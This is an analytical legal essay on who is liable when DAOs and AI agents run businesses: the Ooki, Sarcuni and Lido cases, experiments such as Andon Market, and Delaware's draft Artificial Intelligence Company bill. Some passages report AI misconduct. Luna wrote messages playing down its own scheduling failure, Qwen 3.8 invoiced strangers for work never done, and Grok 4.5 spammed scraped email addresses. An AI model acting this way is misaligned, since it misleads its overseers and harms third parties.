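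Four groups that were not parties to the case then filed amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs to try to influence the ruling. They were the DeFi Education Fund, the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers. Judge William Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider the October order.

The amici's broadest argument was that a DAO is a technology, so suing it was like holding the internet liable. Orrick rejected this, "at least in this specific case". Two people had used the keys to run the protocol through an LLC, and token holders then used the same keys to run it by voting. He reasoned that since the CFTC could have sued the LLC for what it did with the keys, it could sue the DAO for doing the same.

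The amici also argued that the CFTC should identify the people who had broken the law and serve each of them. A message in a chat box might never reach the voters the CFTC called members. The CFTC replied that the law did not require it to serve every member of an association, as the National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update* reports.

At a hearing on December 7, the CFTC disclosed that it knew some token holders lived and did business in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022) reports that Orrick had not known this, and that the CFTC had never explained why it had not served the two it could identify, founders Bean and Kistner. The following week, Orrick ordered the CFTC to serve both founders as token holders. If an association has no agent, a California statute lets a judge order service through one or more of its members, according to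 the same firm's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022). On December 20, Orrick held that service was complete.

The case is therefore weaker authority for serving papers by chat box than it first appears. Willkie's *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023) explains that Orrick thought the DAO already knew about the lawsuit but still wanted the CFTC to serve at least one token holder. A plaintiff who could not identify any holder would have had a weaker argument that service was adequate.

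The amici warned that the CFTC had designed the lawsuit to win by default, since nobody would come forward to defend the DAO. Orrick disagreed, reasoning that the DAO knew about the case and that staying away would be its own "strategic decision". But the amici had a point, because any token holder who hired a lawyer to speak for the DAO would have come close to admitting membership, and the CFTC had just made two members pay.

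### The default judgment

Nobody appeared for the DAO, and on June 8, 2023, Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment against it (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He found that the DAO had illegally offered leveraged trading to the public outside a registered exchange, acted as a futures broker without registering, and failed to check its customers' identities. The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each of the three violations, so the total was $643,542. Orrick noted that this was far less than the $31.8 million penalty in another CFTC case.

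The court's *Judgment* (2023) also permanently bars the DAO from trading commodity interests and from registering with the CFTC. It orders the DAO to take down its website and requires any American web host or domain registrar that learns of the order to do the same. Orrick observed that closing the website might be the only way to give the trading ban any effect. But the smart contracts were on Ethereum, which no web host controls, so someone with enough technical skill could presumably have used them without the website.

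The DAO never appeared, but the amici disputed that it was an association, so the court heard both sides of that question. Orrick concluded that the DAO met both the federal and the Californian definitions. The amici also argued that token holders' votes did not involve the objectionable trading, but Orrick had already found that the holders controlled the keys and, through them, the protocol.

The court examined the facts much less closely. In a default judgment, a judge generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations about liability as true, and Orrick declined to adopt the detailed findings of fact the CFTC had drafted. A DAO that defended itself might show that its holders controlled much less than Ooki's did. Other judges can also disagree, since a federal trial court's decision does not bind them.

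The judgment is against the Ooki DAO alone and does not name any person who has to pay. To collect from individual voters, the CFTC would have had to establish their liability separately. The DAO's treasury was easier to collect from in principle, but paying from it would presumably have required a vote by the same token holders who had stayed away from the lawsuit.

Federal enforcement policy has since become more lenient. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge violations of registration rules in digital-asset cases unless the defendant knew of the rule and broke it willfully. Caroline Pham, then the CFTC's acting chair, directed the agency's staff to follow the new policy. The Ooki case was largely about registration. Kistner's remarks on the public call might have met even this stricter test, but more discreet founders would face less risk of enforcement. The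 policy does not restrict private plaintiffs, who had already begun to sue DAO members directly.

### Sarcuni and the stolen $55 million

In November 2021, less than three months after bZeroX handed over the protocol, a hacker emailed one of its developers a Word document containing malicious software. The developer opened it, and the hacker obtained a private key that unlocked users' funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol used. Users lost about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims said it would take thousands of years to repay them in full.

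Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. bZeroX had dissolved by then, so the users argued that the DAO was a general partnership and that every token holder was a partner. A general partnership is the default form for a business whose owners don't choose another. In California it exists whenever two or more persons "carry on as coowners a business for profit", even if they never meant to form one. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

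In March 2023 the US District Court for the Southern District of California found this theory plausible. Token holders could propose and vote on the DAO's actions, and vote to distribute treasury money among themselves, much as a corporation pays dividends. The defendants argued that the holders controlled only a narrow range of matters and had never agreed to share losses. The judge answered that partners need not control the whole business, and that an agreement to share profits normally implies an agreement to share losses.

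The defendants also argued that making every token holder personally liable would be a "radical expansion" of partnership law. The judge was unsympathetic, because the founders could have registered the DAO as an LLC and had chosen not to. The move meant to protect the protocol from regulators had also removed its owners' limited liability. Bean and Kistner argued that their LLCs protected them, but this failed because the users were suing them as partners in the DAO, not as members of an LLC.

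The website's terms of use did not help either. They were behind a small link at the bottom of the home page, below at least eighteen others, and users never had to agree to them.

The judge let the case continue against Kistner and two investment companies, Hashed International and AGE Crypto GP, but dismissed the claims against bZeroX and the founders' other LLC because the users had not shown that either was a partner. The claim against Bean also failed for the time being, apparently because the court lacked jurisdiction over him. The judge had to assume at this stage that the users' allegations were true, and the case does not appear to have led to a published ruling on what any partner owed.

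### Samuels and the investors in Lido

Lido DAO runs a much larger business. Ethereum pays people who deposit some of its currency, Ether, and help verify transactions. Lido pools its users' Ether and keeps 5% of the rewards, and its token holders vote on who does the verifying. According to the complaint in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Lido had more than $30 billion deposited and over 70 employees. Two of its three founders lived in Cyprus and the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown.

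Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued Lido, claiming that the tokens were securities it should have registered. Samuels also sued four investors as Lido's partners: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly Digital Management and Robot Ventures. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had filed briefs in the Ooki case.

Lido did not respond at first. Judge Vince Chhabria then allowed another method of service, and Samuels's side posted the papers on Lido's forum. The post, *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido*, records that the judge treated Lido as served from June 27, 2024.

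Lido's token holders found a way around the problem that had kept Ooki's holders from appearing in court. A forum proposal, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, called for them to fund a Delaware company, Dolphin CL, LLC, which would hire lawyers and argue that Lido was not a legal entity and could not be sued. Holders cast 51.2 million LDO in favor.

Dolphin told the court that Lido was autonomous software that ran without human management, and that its votes were only "polls". But one of these votes had appointed Dolphin itself. Lido allegedly made decisions by voting, kept a treasury and hired staff, which Chhabria found were "the actions of an entity run by people". Dolphin also argued that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, but Chhabria called this argument circular.

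Paradigm had argued in the Ooki case that a DAO was a technology. When it became a defendant, it and the other investors argued instead that Lido did not resemble a partnership, because California requires every partner to consent before a new one joins, while anyone can buy LDO on an exchange. Chhabria replied that this is only a default rule, which partners can change by an unwritten or even unspoken agreement. Lido's founders had presumably made such an agreement when they designed it to let people join by buying tokens. The same flexibility in business law that Bayern relies on to remove the last human from an LLC helped to make token holders liable here.

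Chhabria then considered each investor's conduct. Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO and, according to Lido's website, offered its expertise on governance. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would participate in governance. Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote in favor of selling itself more. Chhabria found it plausible that all three were partners. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint did not show that it had done anything except buy tokens.

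Miles Jennings of a16z crypto, whose firm was one of the defendants, said that under this ruling even posting in a forum could make someone liable, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. The decision does not go that far. Samuels claimed only that holders with enough tokens to participate meaningfully in the business were partners, and Chhabria dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures even though it had bought into a sale of 30 million LDO. Jennings still had some reason to worry, because Chhabria left open the possibility that the evidence would show a wider partnership, including everyone who had voted or even everyone who held a token.

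Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* records that in January 2025 a law firm asked to help lead the case for the investors who had lost money. Since then, no court appears to have published a decision on whether Paradigm or the others must pay.

Lido is still in business, and its *Recap* (2026), an update for token holders, reports that all protocol fees go to the DAO's treasury, which the holders control. Foundations, which are legal entities, now do some of the work with grants from the DAO, but they may not protect the holders much. In the lawsuit, Dolphin pointed out that Lido's founders had already set up some companies, but Chhabria gave this little weight because the companies only ran a website and disclaimed any control over the DAO. A legal wrapper is more likely to limit liability if it runs the business that creates the debts. Lido's update describes the reverse, with the token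 holders keeping the power to oversee the foundations and intervene in them.

### The accident under an unregistered DAO

Suppose the parcel-delivery business operates in California as an unregistered DAO. The founder and 200 token holders vote on its policies and can share its profits, while the software runs the vehicles. When the business injures the cyclist, it owes $400,000 but has only $60,000.

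If a court treats the DAO as a general partnership, the cyclist can collect the missing $340,000 from the partners. Each of them can owe the whole amount, so the cyclist could collect it all from the richest one, who would then have to ask the others to contribute. But a judgment against the DAO alone, like the one against Ooki, would not be enough. In California, a judgment against a partnership is not by itself a judgment against any partner, so the cyclist has to sue the partners as well as the DAO.

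The cyclist would not need to show that any particular partner had been careless. If the DAO is liable for installing a faulty driving update, even a partner who voted against the update owes the money. In a Wyoming DAO LLC, that token holder would not owe anything merely for being a member.

The cyclist's negligence claim would also be simpler than the one in the Sarcuni case. California courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the users who lost cryptocurrency had to show a special relationship with the DAO. The cyclist wouldn't need to show one with the van's owner, because people generally have a duty not to injure others physically.

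How much each partner would finally pay depends on who counts as one. Suppose 40 people, including the founder, have ever voted, and only the founder and three investment funds hold enough tokens to influence the results. The three cases suggest different answers:

| Theory | Who belongs to the delivery DAO | Equal share of the $340,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC in Ooki | The 40 people who have voted | $8,500 |
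| Users in Sarcuni | All 201 token holders, including the founder | About $1,690 |
| Samuels in Lido | The founder and the three funds | $85,000 |

The CFTC treated the DAO as an association, not a partnership, but it also held the founders personally liable as members. The shares in the table assume that everyone can pay. If most of the 201 holders were anonymous or had no money, the few whom the cyclist could find and collect from would bear the loss.

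Finding the token holders could be difficult. The CFTC could name only two of Ooki's, its publicly known founders. The blockchain would show which digital wallets held tokens on the day of the crash, but not who owned the wallets. The date matters because new partners are not personally liable for debts from before they joined. The cyclist could ask a court to make a crypto exchange identify its customers, but this would not reveal holders who had never used an exchange. The investment funds would be the best defendants, since funds often announce their investments and have money to pay.

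The cyclist would be in a much weaker position if no humans held tokens. Suppose the founder had given every token to wallets that the software controlled and then walked away. A partnership needs at least two persons, and software is not a person. Orrick and Chhabria both rejected the argument that a DAO is only technology, because people voted in it and controlled it. That argument might be correct here, but it would not protect the founder. The business would have no legal existence separate from the people behind it, so a court might find that the founder still owned the vehicles and the $60,000. If the court did not, the cyclist would have to prove that the founder had been careless in starting the business.

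## AI systems that already run a business or control money

In a 2014 essay, Bayern imagined vending machines run by software. AI agents have since run real ones, as well as a shop, a café and several online businesses. One chatbot has become known for a cryptocurrency fortune. None of these is known to be a memberless LLC. Each has a company or a person behind it, even where the publicity describes the AI as the owner.

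### How Luna runs a shop

Andon Labs, an AI research company in San Francisco, tests how AI agents behave with real money and real customers. In an early test at the office of the AI developer Anthropic, a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a shop out of a mini-fridge. Claude researched what to sell, and Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better with a vending machine.

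Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood and, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, let an AI agent called Luna do what it wanted with the space. The company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna, which runs on Claude, decided to sell books, candles, art prints and similar goods. It set the prices, advertised for staff and hired two full-time workers. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

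Luna makes most everyday decisions alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog written in Luna's voice, cites orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand. But in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna told a reporter that it asks a "board" to approve changes to opening hours, big purchases and new policies. The board consists of Andon Labs staff, whom Luna also called advisers, so it is probably not a board of directors in the legal sense.

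The board sometimes pushes Luna to be more independent. Luna said that one member had told it to do its own analysis and stop deferring everything. The same member intervened when Luna kept reordering bottled water without checking whether the shop needed any.

### Sales, mistakes and a dismissal

In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that was unlikely. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a soda, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, although a human clerk was standing at the counter. Luna misheard the brand name Olipop as "lollipop".

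Luna bought a tungsten cube for $162 and sold it for $225, a gross profit of $63. At that margin, the shop would have to sell about 120 cubes a month to cover its reported monthly rent of $7,500.

Co-founder Axel Backlund told ABC7 News in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that Luna also once failed to schedule any staff for three days, then wrote messages playing down the mistake. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk thought Luna was a "decent manager" but sometimes ignored its instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot. He said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

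In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna kept forgiving the lateness because it had lost track of the handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) says Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".

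That second instruction comes close to suggesting the answer. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out, so the dismissal is weak evidence that Luna can manage staff alone. The humans' role also casts doubt on Petersson's claim, reported by Lichtenberg, that the company's AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers.

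Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm. The company signed the lease and gave an agent called Mona control of the business, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities, but Mona made mistakes when ordering food. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

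### Who owns Andon Market

Andon Market's home page calls it "San Francisco's first AI-owned retail store". Luna told Sherwood News "I own and operate Andon Market", but later in the same interview said that Andon Labs Inc. owned all of it. These contradictory statements are poor evidence of who owns the shop, but Andon Labs' ownership fits the other facts, because the company signed the lease and formally employs the staff, and software cannot own a shop.

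Luna can use the shop's bank account, as a bookkeeper might, but doesn't own the money in it. It is less clear whether the account is in the name of Andon Labs or a subsidiary. Claw Times reports that Luna uploaded the business's articles of incorporation when it posted its first job advertisements, which suggests that the shop belongs to a registered corporation but doesn't show which one.

Luna therefore manages most of the business, under supervision, while Andon Labs pays for it and appears to own it. Three years' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, far more than Luna's whole budget. If Luna spent all of that budget, the landlord and the workers could still demand their rent and wages from Andon Labs.

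When Sherwood News asked who would negotiate with a union, Luna answered that the staff would be bargaining with Luna, as the owner. That answer seems mistaken, because the legal duty to bargain would fall on Andon Labs as their employer. Andon Labs could presumably let Luna handle some of the negotiations.

### Truth Terminal's money

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes and manifestos on social media. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, created it in 2024. Crypto traders created a token called GOAT in response to its posts, and the tokens set aside for the chatbot were soon worth more than $1 million, according to the introduction to CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

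Others donated more tokens. CryptoRank, a crypto news site, described a collection of over 500 joke-themed tokens valued at $43 million. That figure overstates what anyone could have spent, because selling large amounts would have crashed the prices of many of them.

Ayrey has said publicly that he manages Truth Terminal's wallet. In a statement reported in ChainCatcher's *The personally held GOAT will not be sold for now*, he promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity and to leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent system for governing them.

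*Truth Terminal*, an unsigned All Global News article, claims instead that withdrawals from a wallet set up for a $50,000 bitcoin grant from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen need the approval of both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". Ayrey's own statement is better evidence than this article. The two accounts may describe different wallets or different times, but humans control the money in both.

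Ayrey later privately sold the chatbot's holdings of another token, Fartcoin. He required the buyer to hold the tokens responsibly, according to Jakobson in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*.

Ayrey was still building a nonprofit foundation for Truth Terminal when the BBC published *An AI became a crypto millionaire* in October 2025. He wanted the foundation to protect the chatbot's autonomy until governments gave AIs legal rights. According to CryptoRank, he had decided to create it by early 2025. It is unclear whether the foundation has been registered or holds any of the tokens.

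Ayrey asks Truth Terminal what it wants and tries to act on its answers. This looks a little like Bayern's operating agreement, which gives legal effect to a program's output, but Ayrey has no known obligation to comply. The chatbot writes the posts, and Ayrey, perhaps with a council, manages the money.

It is harder to say who owns the tokens. Software cannot legally receive a gift, even if some donors thought they were giving them to an AI. Without a foundation or trust, Ayrey most likely owns the tokens, although a court might find that he accepted them for a particular purpose and could not spend them on himself. He would also be the obvious person to sue if one of Truth Terminal's posts defamed somebody. With no registered entity in between, a successful claimant could pursue his personal property.

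### Three businesses that Skyfall bought

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, buys small businesses and puts AI agents in charge of them. By November 2026, its system, Steve-001, was running three online businesses (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

One business's monthly revenue had risen 127.7% since the purchase. Another's was still about 3% below its starting level, and the third business was too new to judge. These results are better than Andon Market's, but they don't show that the agents made a profit, because a business can raise its revenue by spending heavily on advertising.

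The agents also got stuck on a website update. A growth agent assigned it to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back, and the two kept passing it to each other. One of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Steve-001 eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disagreements.

Skyfall owns the three businesses, and its agents manage them under a human. Who owes a business's debts depends on what Skyfall bought. If it bought a company, that company owes its own debts, and Skyfall, as the owner, is normally not liable for them. If Skyfall bought only a website and a customer list and runs the business itself, it owes any debts the business incurs.

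Steve-001 took over businesses that already had customers, and Skyfall remained their owner. There is no well-documented case of an AI agent forming a company and legally owning it.

### Businesses that AI models started themselves

Other experiments have tested whether AI models can start a business. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours they had earned nothing. The lab had spent about $2,800 on running the models, and the models had spent another $360.

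One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Most of the models spent the majority of their time paused by choice.

Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. A recipient who had paid one would naturally have sought a refund from the lab, since Qwen has no money of its own. In a California court, the lab could not have defended itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously.

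In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a larger test with newer models. Three models each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and ran for 77 hours without human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money.

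| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and finished first mainly because it spent so little. A model that did nothing would have beaten it. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of how these models would do over a year.

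The agents in all these experiments could do many of the jobs in a small business, such as buying stock, building a website and hiring staff. They were much less reliable at noticing that a plan was failing or remembering their own rules for months. Luna runs on an older model than the ones in the December test, so a newer agent running the same shop might not make the same mistakes.

### The accident when a company owns the business

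Suppose a corporation like Andon Labs owns the parcel-delivery business directly and an agent like Luna manages it. The corporation gave the agent $100,000, and $60,000 is left when one of the vehicles injures the cyclist.

The cyclist is far better off here than with a memberless LLC, because the $60,000 is only a budget. The corporation owes the whole $400,000, so if it has $5 million in other assets, the cyclist can collect in full.

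If the corporation had put the business into a separate LLC with only $60,000, the cyclist would again be $340,000 short unless a court pierced the veil or the parent corporation had itself been careless. As with Luna's lost handbook, the agent might already have lost track of the brake-inspection schedule once. If the parent's staff had noticed but left the agent in charge of the vehicles, the cyclist would have a good negligence claim against the parent.

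In a business like Luna's, the owner can remind the agent of its rules, replace it or close the shop. A founder who uses Bayern's technique gives up those powers by withdrawing. Better software would need fewer reminders, but it would not make the business more independent in law. If Luna had made a profit, the money would have belonged to the shop's owner.

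## Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Luna runs Andon Market, but the business legally belongs to a company that people own and control. A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would make an AI agent the legally recognized manager of a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that the bill specifically allows AI agents to be managers, unlike the state laws for blockchain-based businesses. An AIC also differs from Bayern's memberless LLC because it must always have an owner, who must keep enough money in it.

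### How the draft came about

In 2025 Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, asked the state's AI Commission whether an AI agent should be able to form an LLC. GovTech reports that Patibanda-Sanchez thought existing law probably prevented this because of the "human touches" in Delaware's corporate rules. A state resolution gave the commission until January 2026 to draft a law for a regulatory sandbox, an officially supervised trial of a new kind of business under relaxed rules. In the announcement on Delaware News, the state's news site, Patibanda-Sanchez told AI companies that "if you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be."

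In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project, according to the news site Spotlight Delaware. The draft is dated June 2, 2026. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

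In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan to a business audience in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to use AICs.

The draft includes only part of what Cuban wanted. An AI agent could manage an AIC but could not create one, because the future owner has to sign the founding certificate and a state committee has to approve the plan first. The headline of Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (2026) is therefore accurate about running a business but not about setting one up.

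### The state-supervised trial

A business that wants to run an AIC would apply to a committee with ten voting members. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the other members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, the chair of the AI Commission, four people appointed by the governor and two appointed by the Secretary of State. The governor and the Secretary could remove their appointees at any time. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and a rejected applicant could not appeal to a court.

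The application has to describe the business, its risks and how the applicant would close it down. It also lists any state laws, regulations or licensing rules the applicant wants to be exempt from. The agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer-protection laws always apply. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the group that proposed the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that he would not know which rules applicants would name until people applied.

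Each test can last up to 24 months and the whole program 30, so only companies that register in the first six months can count on a full test. The timetable is flawed because the committee's final report, which should help legislators decide what to do next, might not be due until six months after the law expires. This could happen if the state takes all six months the draft allows for starting the program, which would then end just as the law expired, 36 months after enactment.

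During the trial, an AIC can test its business only with a "counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individual people. Under a literal reading, an AIC could deliver parcels for a florist's company but not for someone sending a birthday present. The drafters may not have meant to exclude individuals, since the AIC must also explain to its counterparties how to make a consumer-protection complaint.

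Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose who owns it, that the business is a temporary test with an expected end date, and that Delaware does not endorse it. It must also mention the owner's liability shield and give contact details for complaints. A counterparty that proceeds after receiving these disclosures accepts that only the Court of Chancery, a Delaware business court that sits without a jury, can decide disputes about the transaction.

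Applicants must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the AI agent, and must describe their emergency measures for stopping it. A sworn statement is weak evidence that a shutdown would work, though the committee can ask for more. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. The draft also lets the Secretary of State order the dissolution without going to court, for example if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is about to break the law. The owner can appeal only to the committee that the Secretary of State chairs.

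The public would see little of the trial. Everything a company submits to the committee, including its periodic reports, is exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, and committee members must keep it confidential. Quinn thinks this raises a big transparency question. Officials can share the records with other agencies and with federal and foreign regulators, but a florist deciding whether to use the delivery company could not use the Act to find out how many crashes the company had reported. The owner must keep its own records for at least two years after the test, and someone suing an AIC could ask a court to make the owner produce them.

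### An AI manager and exactly one member

The member chooses an AI agent as the manager. In the draft, "person" includes an AI agent when it refers to the manager, and the manager can legally act for the company. Software would therefore get its authority directly from the statute, not through an operating agreement as in Bayern's technique. The AI agent still would not be a legal person. The vans and the bank account would belong to the AIC.

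The AI manager must keep a signed record of every action it takes. If the company loses its manager, the member has to run the business personally until it appoints another AI agent, which it must do within 30 days. The member also owes the company duties of loyalty and care.

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could do almost anything in business, even file and defend lawsuits. The draft would let an agent defend a lawsuit, but only the member could start one in the AIC's name. If a customer refused to pay for deliveries, the agent could send reminders, but the member would have to sue.

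An AIC's certificate must name its member and describe the company's purpose in reasonable detail, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate need not do. The company must also give its registered agent the details of a human contact, called the member representative. The agent must have a staffed office in Delaware and forward any court papers to both the company and the representative. The representative accepts the authority of Delaware's courts but is not liable for the company's debts. An AIC pays the state an annual tax of $1,000, and the state cancels its certificate after three years of nonpayment.

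These rules block the direct route to a memberless company. Under section 81-601, an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, whereas the model LLC act allows 90 days. Section 81-205 prevents the operating agreement from changing this, so Bayern's argument from the model act would not work for an AIC. Two AICs cannot own each other either, because section 81-201 forbids an AIC to be the member of another AIC.

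### Whether the member could itself lack humans

The AIC's member does not have to be human. It can be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and during the trial it must be an entity because individuals cannot apply. The phrase "only a single human needed" in Cawley's headline is true of the contact person but not of the owner.

A founder could therefore try to remove the humans from the company that owns the AIC. Suppose an ordinary LLC called Parcel Holdings is the member of the AIC that runs the delivery vans. The founder is the only member of Parcel Holdings and withdraws once the committee has approved the application. If Bayern's technique works for ordinary Delaware LLCs, Parcel Holdings continues without members, and the AIC still has exactly one member. If it doesn't work, the founder could have Parcel Holdings and a second LLC own each other. The AIC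 might even own the LLC that owns it, since section 81-201 only bans one AIC from directly owning another.

The committee is the main obstacle to this plan. It can ask who owns Parcel Holdings and make its approval conditional on a human staying in control. But the draft itself does not require Parcel Holdings to report changes in its own membership. The human contact could be a nominee, like the directors for hire LoPucki describes. Software would then make the decisions for both the AIC and the member that is supposed to supervise it.

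Adopting Wyoming's rule that a DAO must dissolve when no natural person controls it would be a simple way to fill this gap. The gap would matter more after the trial, because Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into Delaware's ordinary law if the tests go well, and the committee would then presumably stop screening applicants.

### What the agent is presumed to know and intend

Many legal claims depend on a defendant's knowledge or intent, which are hard to define for software. Section 81-103 uses presumptions to avoid this problem. A court would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.

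Suppose the delivery company's agent sells a used van and tells the buyer that it has never been in a crash, although repair records in the agent's memory show that it has. The company would have trouble arguing that the agent had not looked at those records. The words "can derive" cover much more. If the agent could have worked out from the vans' stopping distances that their brakes were failing, the company might be presumed to know this even if the agent never did the calculation. The rule would become stricter as AI agents improved. The draft does not specify what evidence, if any, would overcome the presumption.

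A court would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. This could treat carelessness as intent. A crash is a foreseeable result of sending out a van with worn brakes, so a court might presume that the agent meant to cause one. That might help the cyclist claim punitive damages, but it could also give an insurer a reason not to pay, because liability policies commonly exclude intended harm.

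Neither presumption applies to the member. A creditor needs evidence to prove what the member knew, and the manager's log of its actions might provide some. If the log shows that the manager reported the worn brakes to the member in March and the crash happened in May, the member will find it hard to claim ignorance. The Innovation Attorney's commentary *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, written by a lawyer who drafts Delaware operating agreements, asks whether the log could defeat the member's liability shield.

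### The member's shield and its exceptions

Section 81-303 gives the member the ordinary limited liability of an LLC's owner and adds a protection that ordinary LLC law does not spell out. When one owner controls a company completely, a creditor may argue that the company was only the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. Both arguments would be natural against an AIC's member, who picks the AI agent and can change its training. The draft blocks them if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act in question.

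To meet that test, an AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts as they come due. It must hold cash, or investments it can quickly turn into cash, at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. The draft doesn't include a figure for the minimum or a formula for choosing one.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member loses the shield by failing to capitalize the company. Section 81-303 is less strict. It only allows a creditor to make the two arguments again, and the creditor still has to win one of them.

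Even when the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable for using it to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines that phrase more broadly than the word "willful" suggests, including violations that the member merely should have recognized. The member is also liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. As with an LLC, the liability shield does not cover the member's own negligence.

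Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and needed a better justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But someone who owns an ordinary LLC and follows an AI agent's advice on everything already has most of this protection, with no minimum capital. The AIC's member gets a somewhat stronger shield in return for contributing capital. Whether this is good for creditors depends largely on how much money the member must put in after something goes wrong.

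### The accident under an AIC

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $100,000 and the parcel-delivery business is an AIC owned by an ordinary Delaware LLC. The AIC's only assets are $60,000 in cash, so it is already $40,000 below the minimum when one of its vehicles injures the cyclist. The cyclist wins $400,000.

Section 81-402 requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member is liable to the company for those contributions, and a creditor can enforce that obligation. After the crash, the company has $60,000 and owes $400,000. Its assets have to exceed that debt plus the $100,000 minimum, so the member must add about $440,000.

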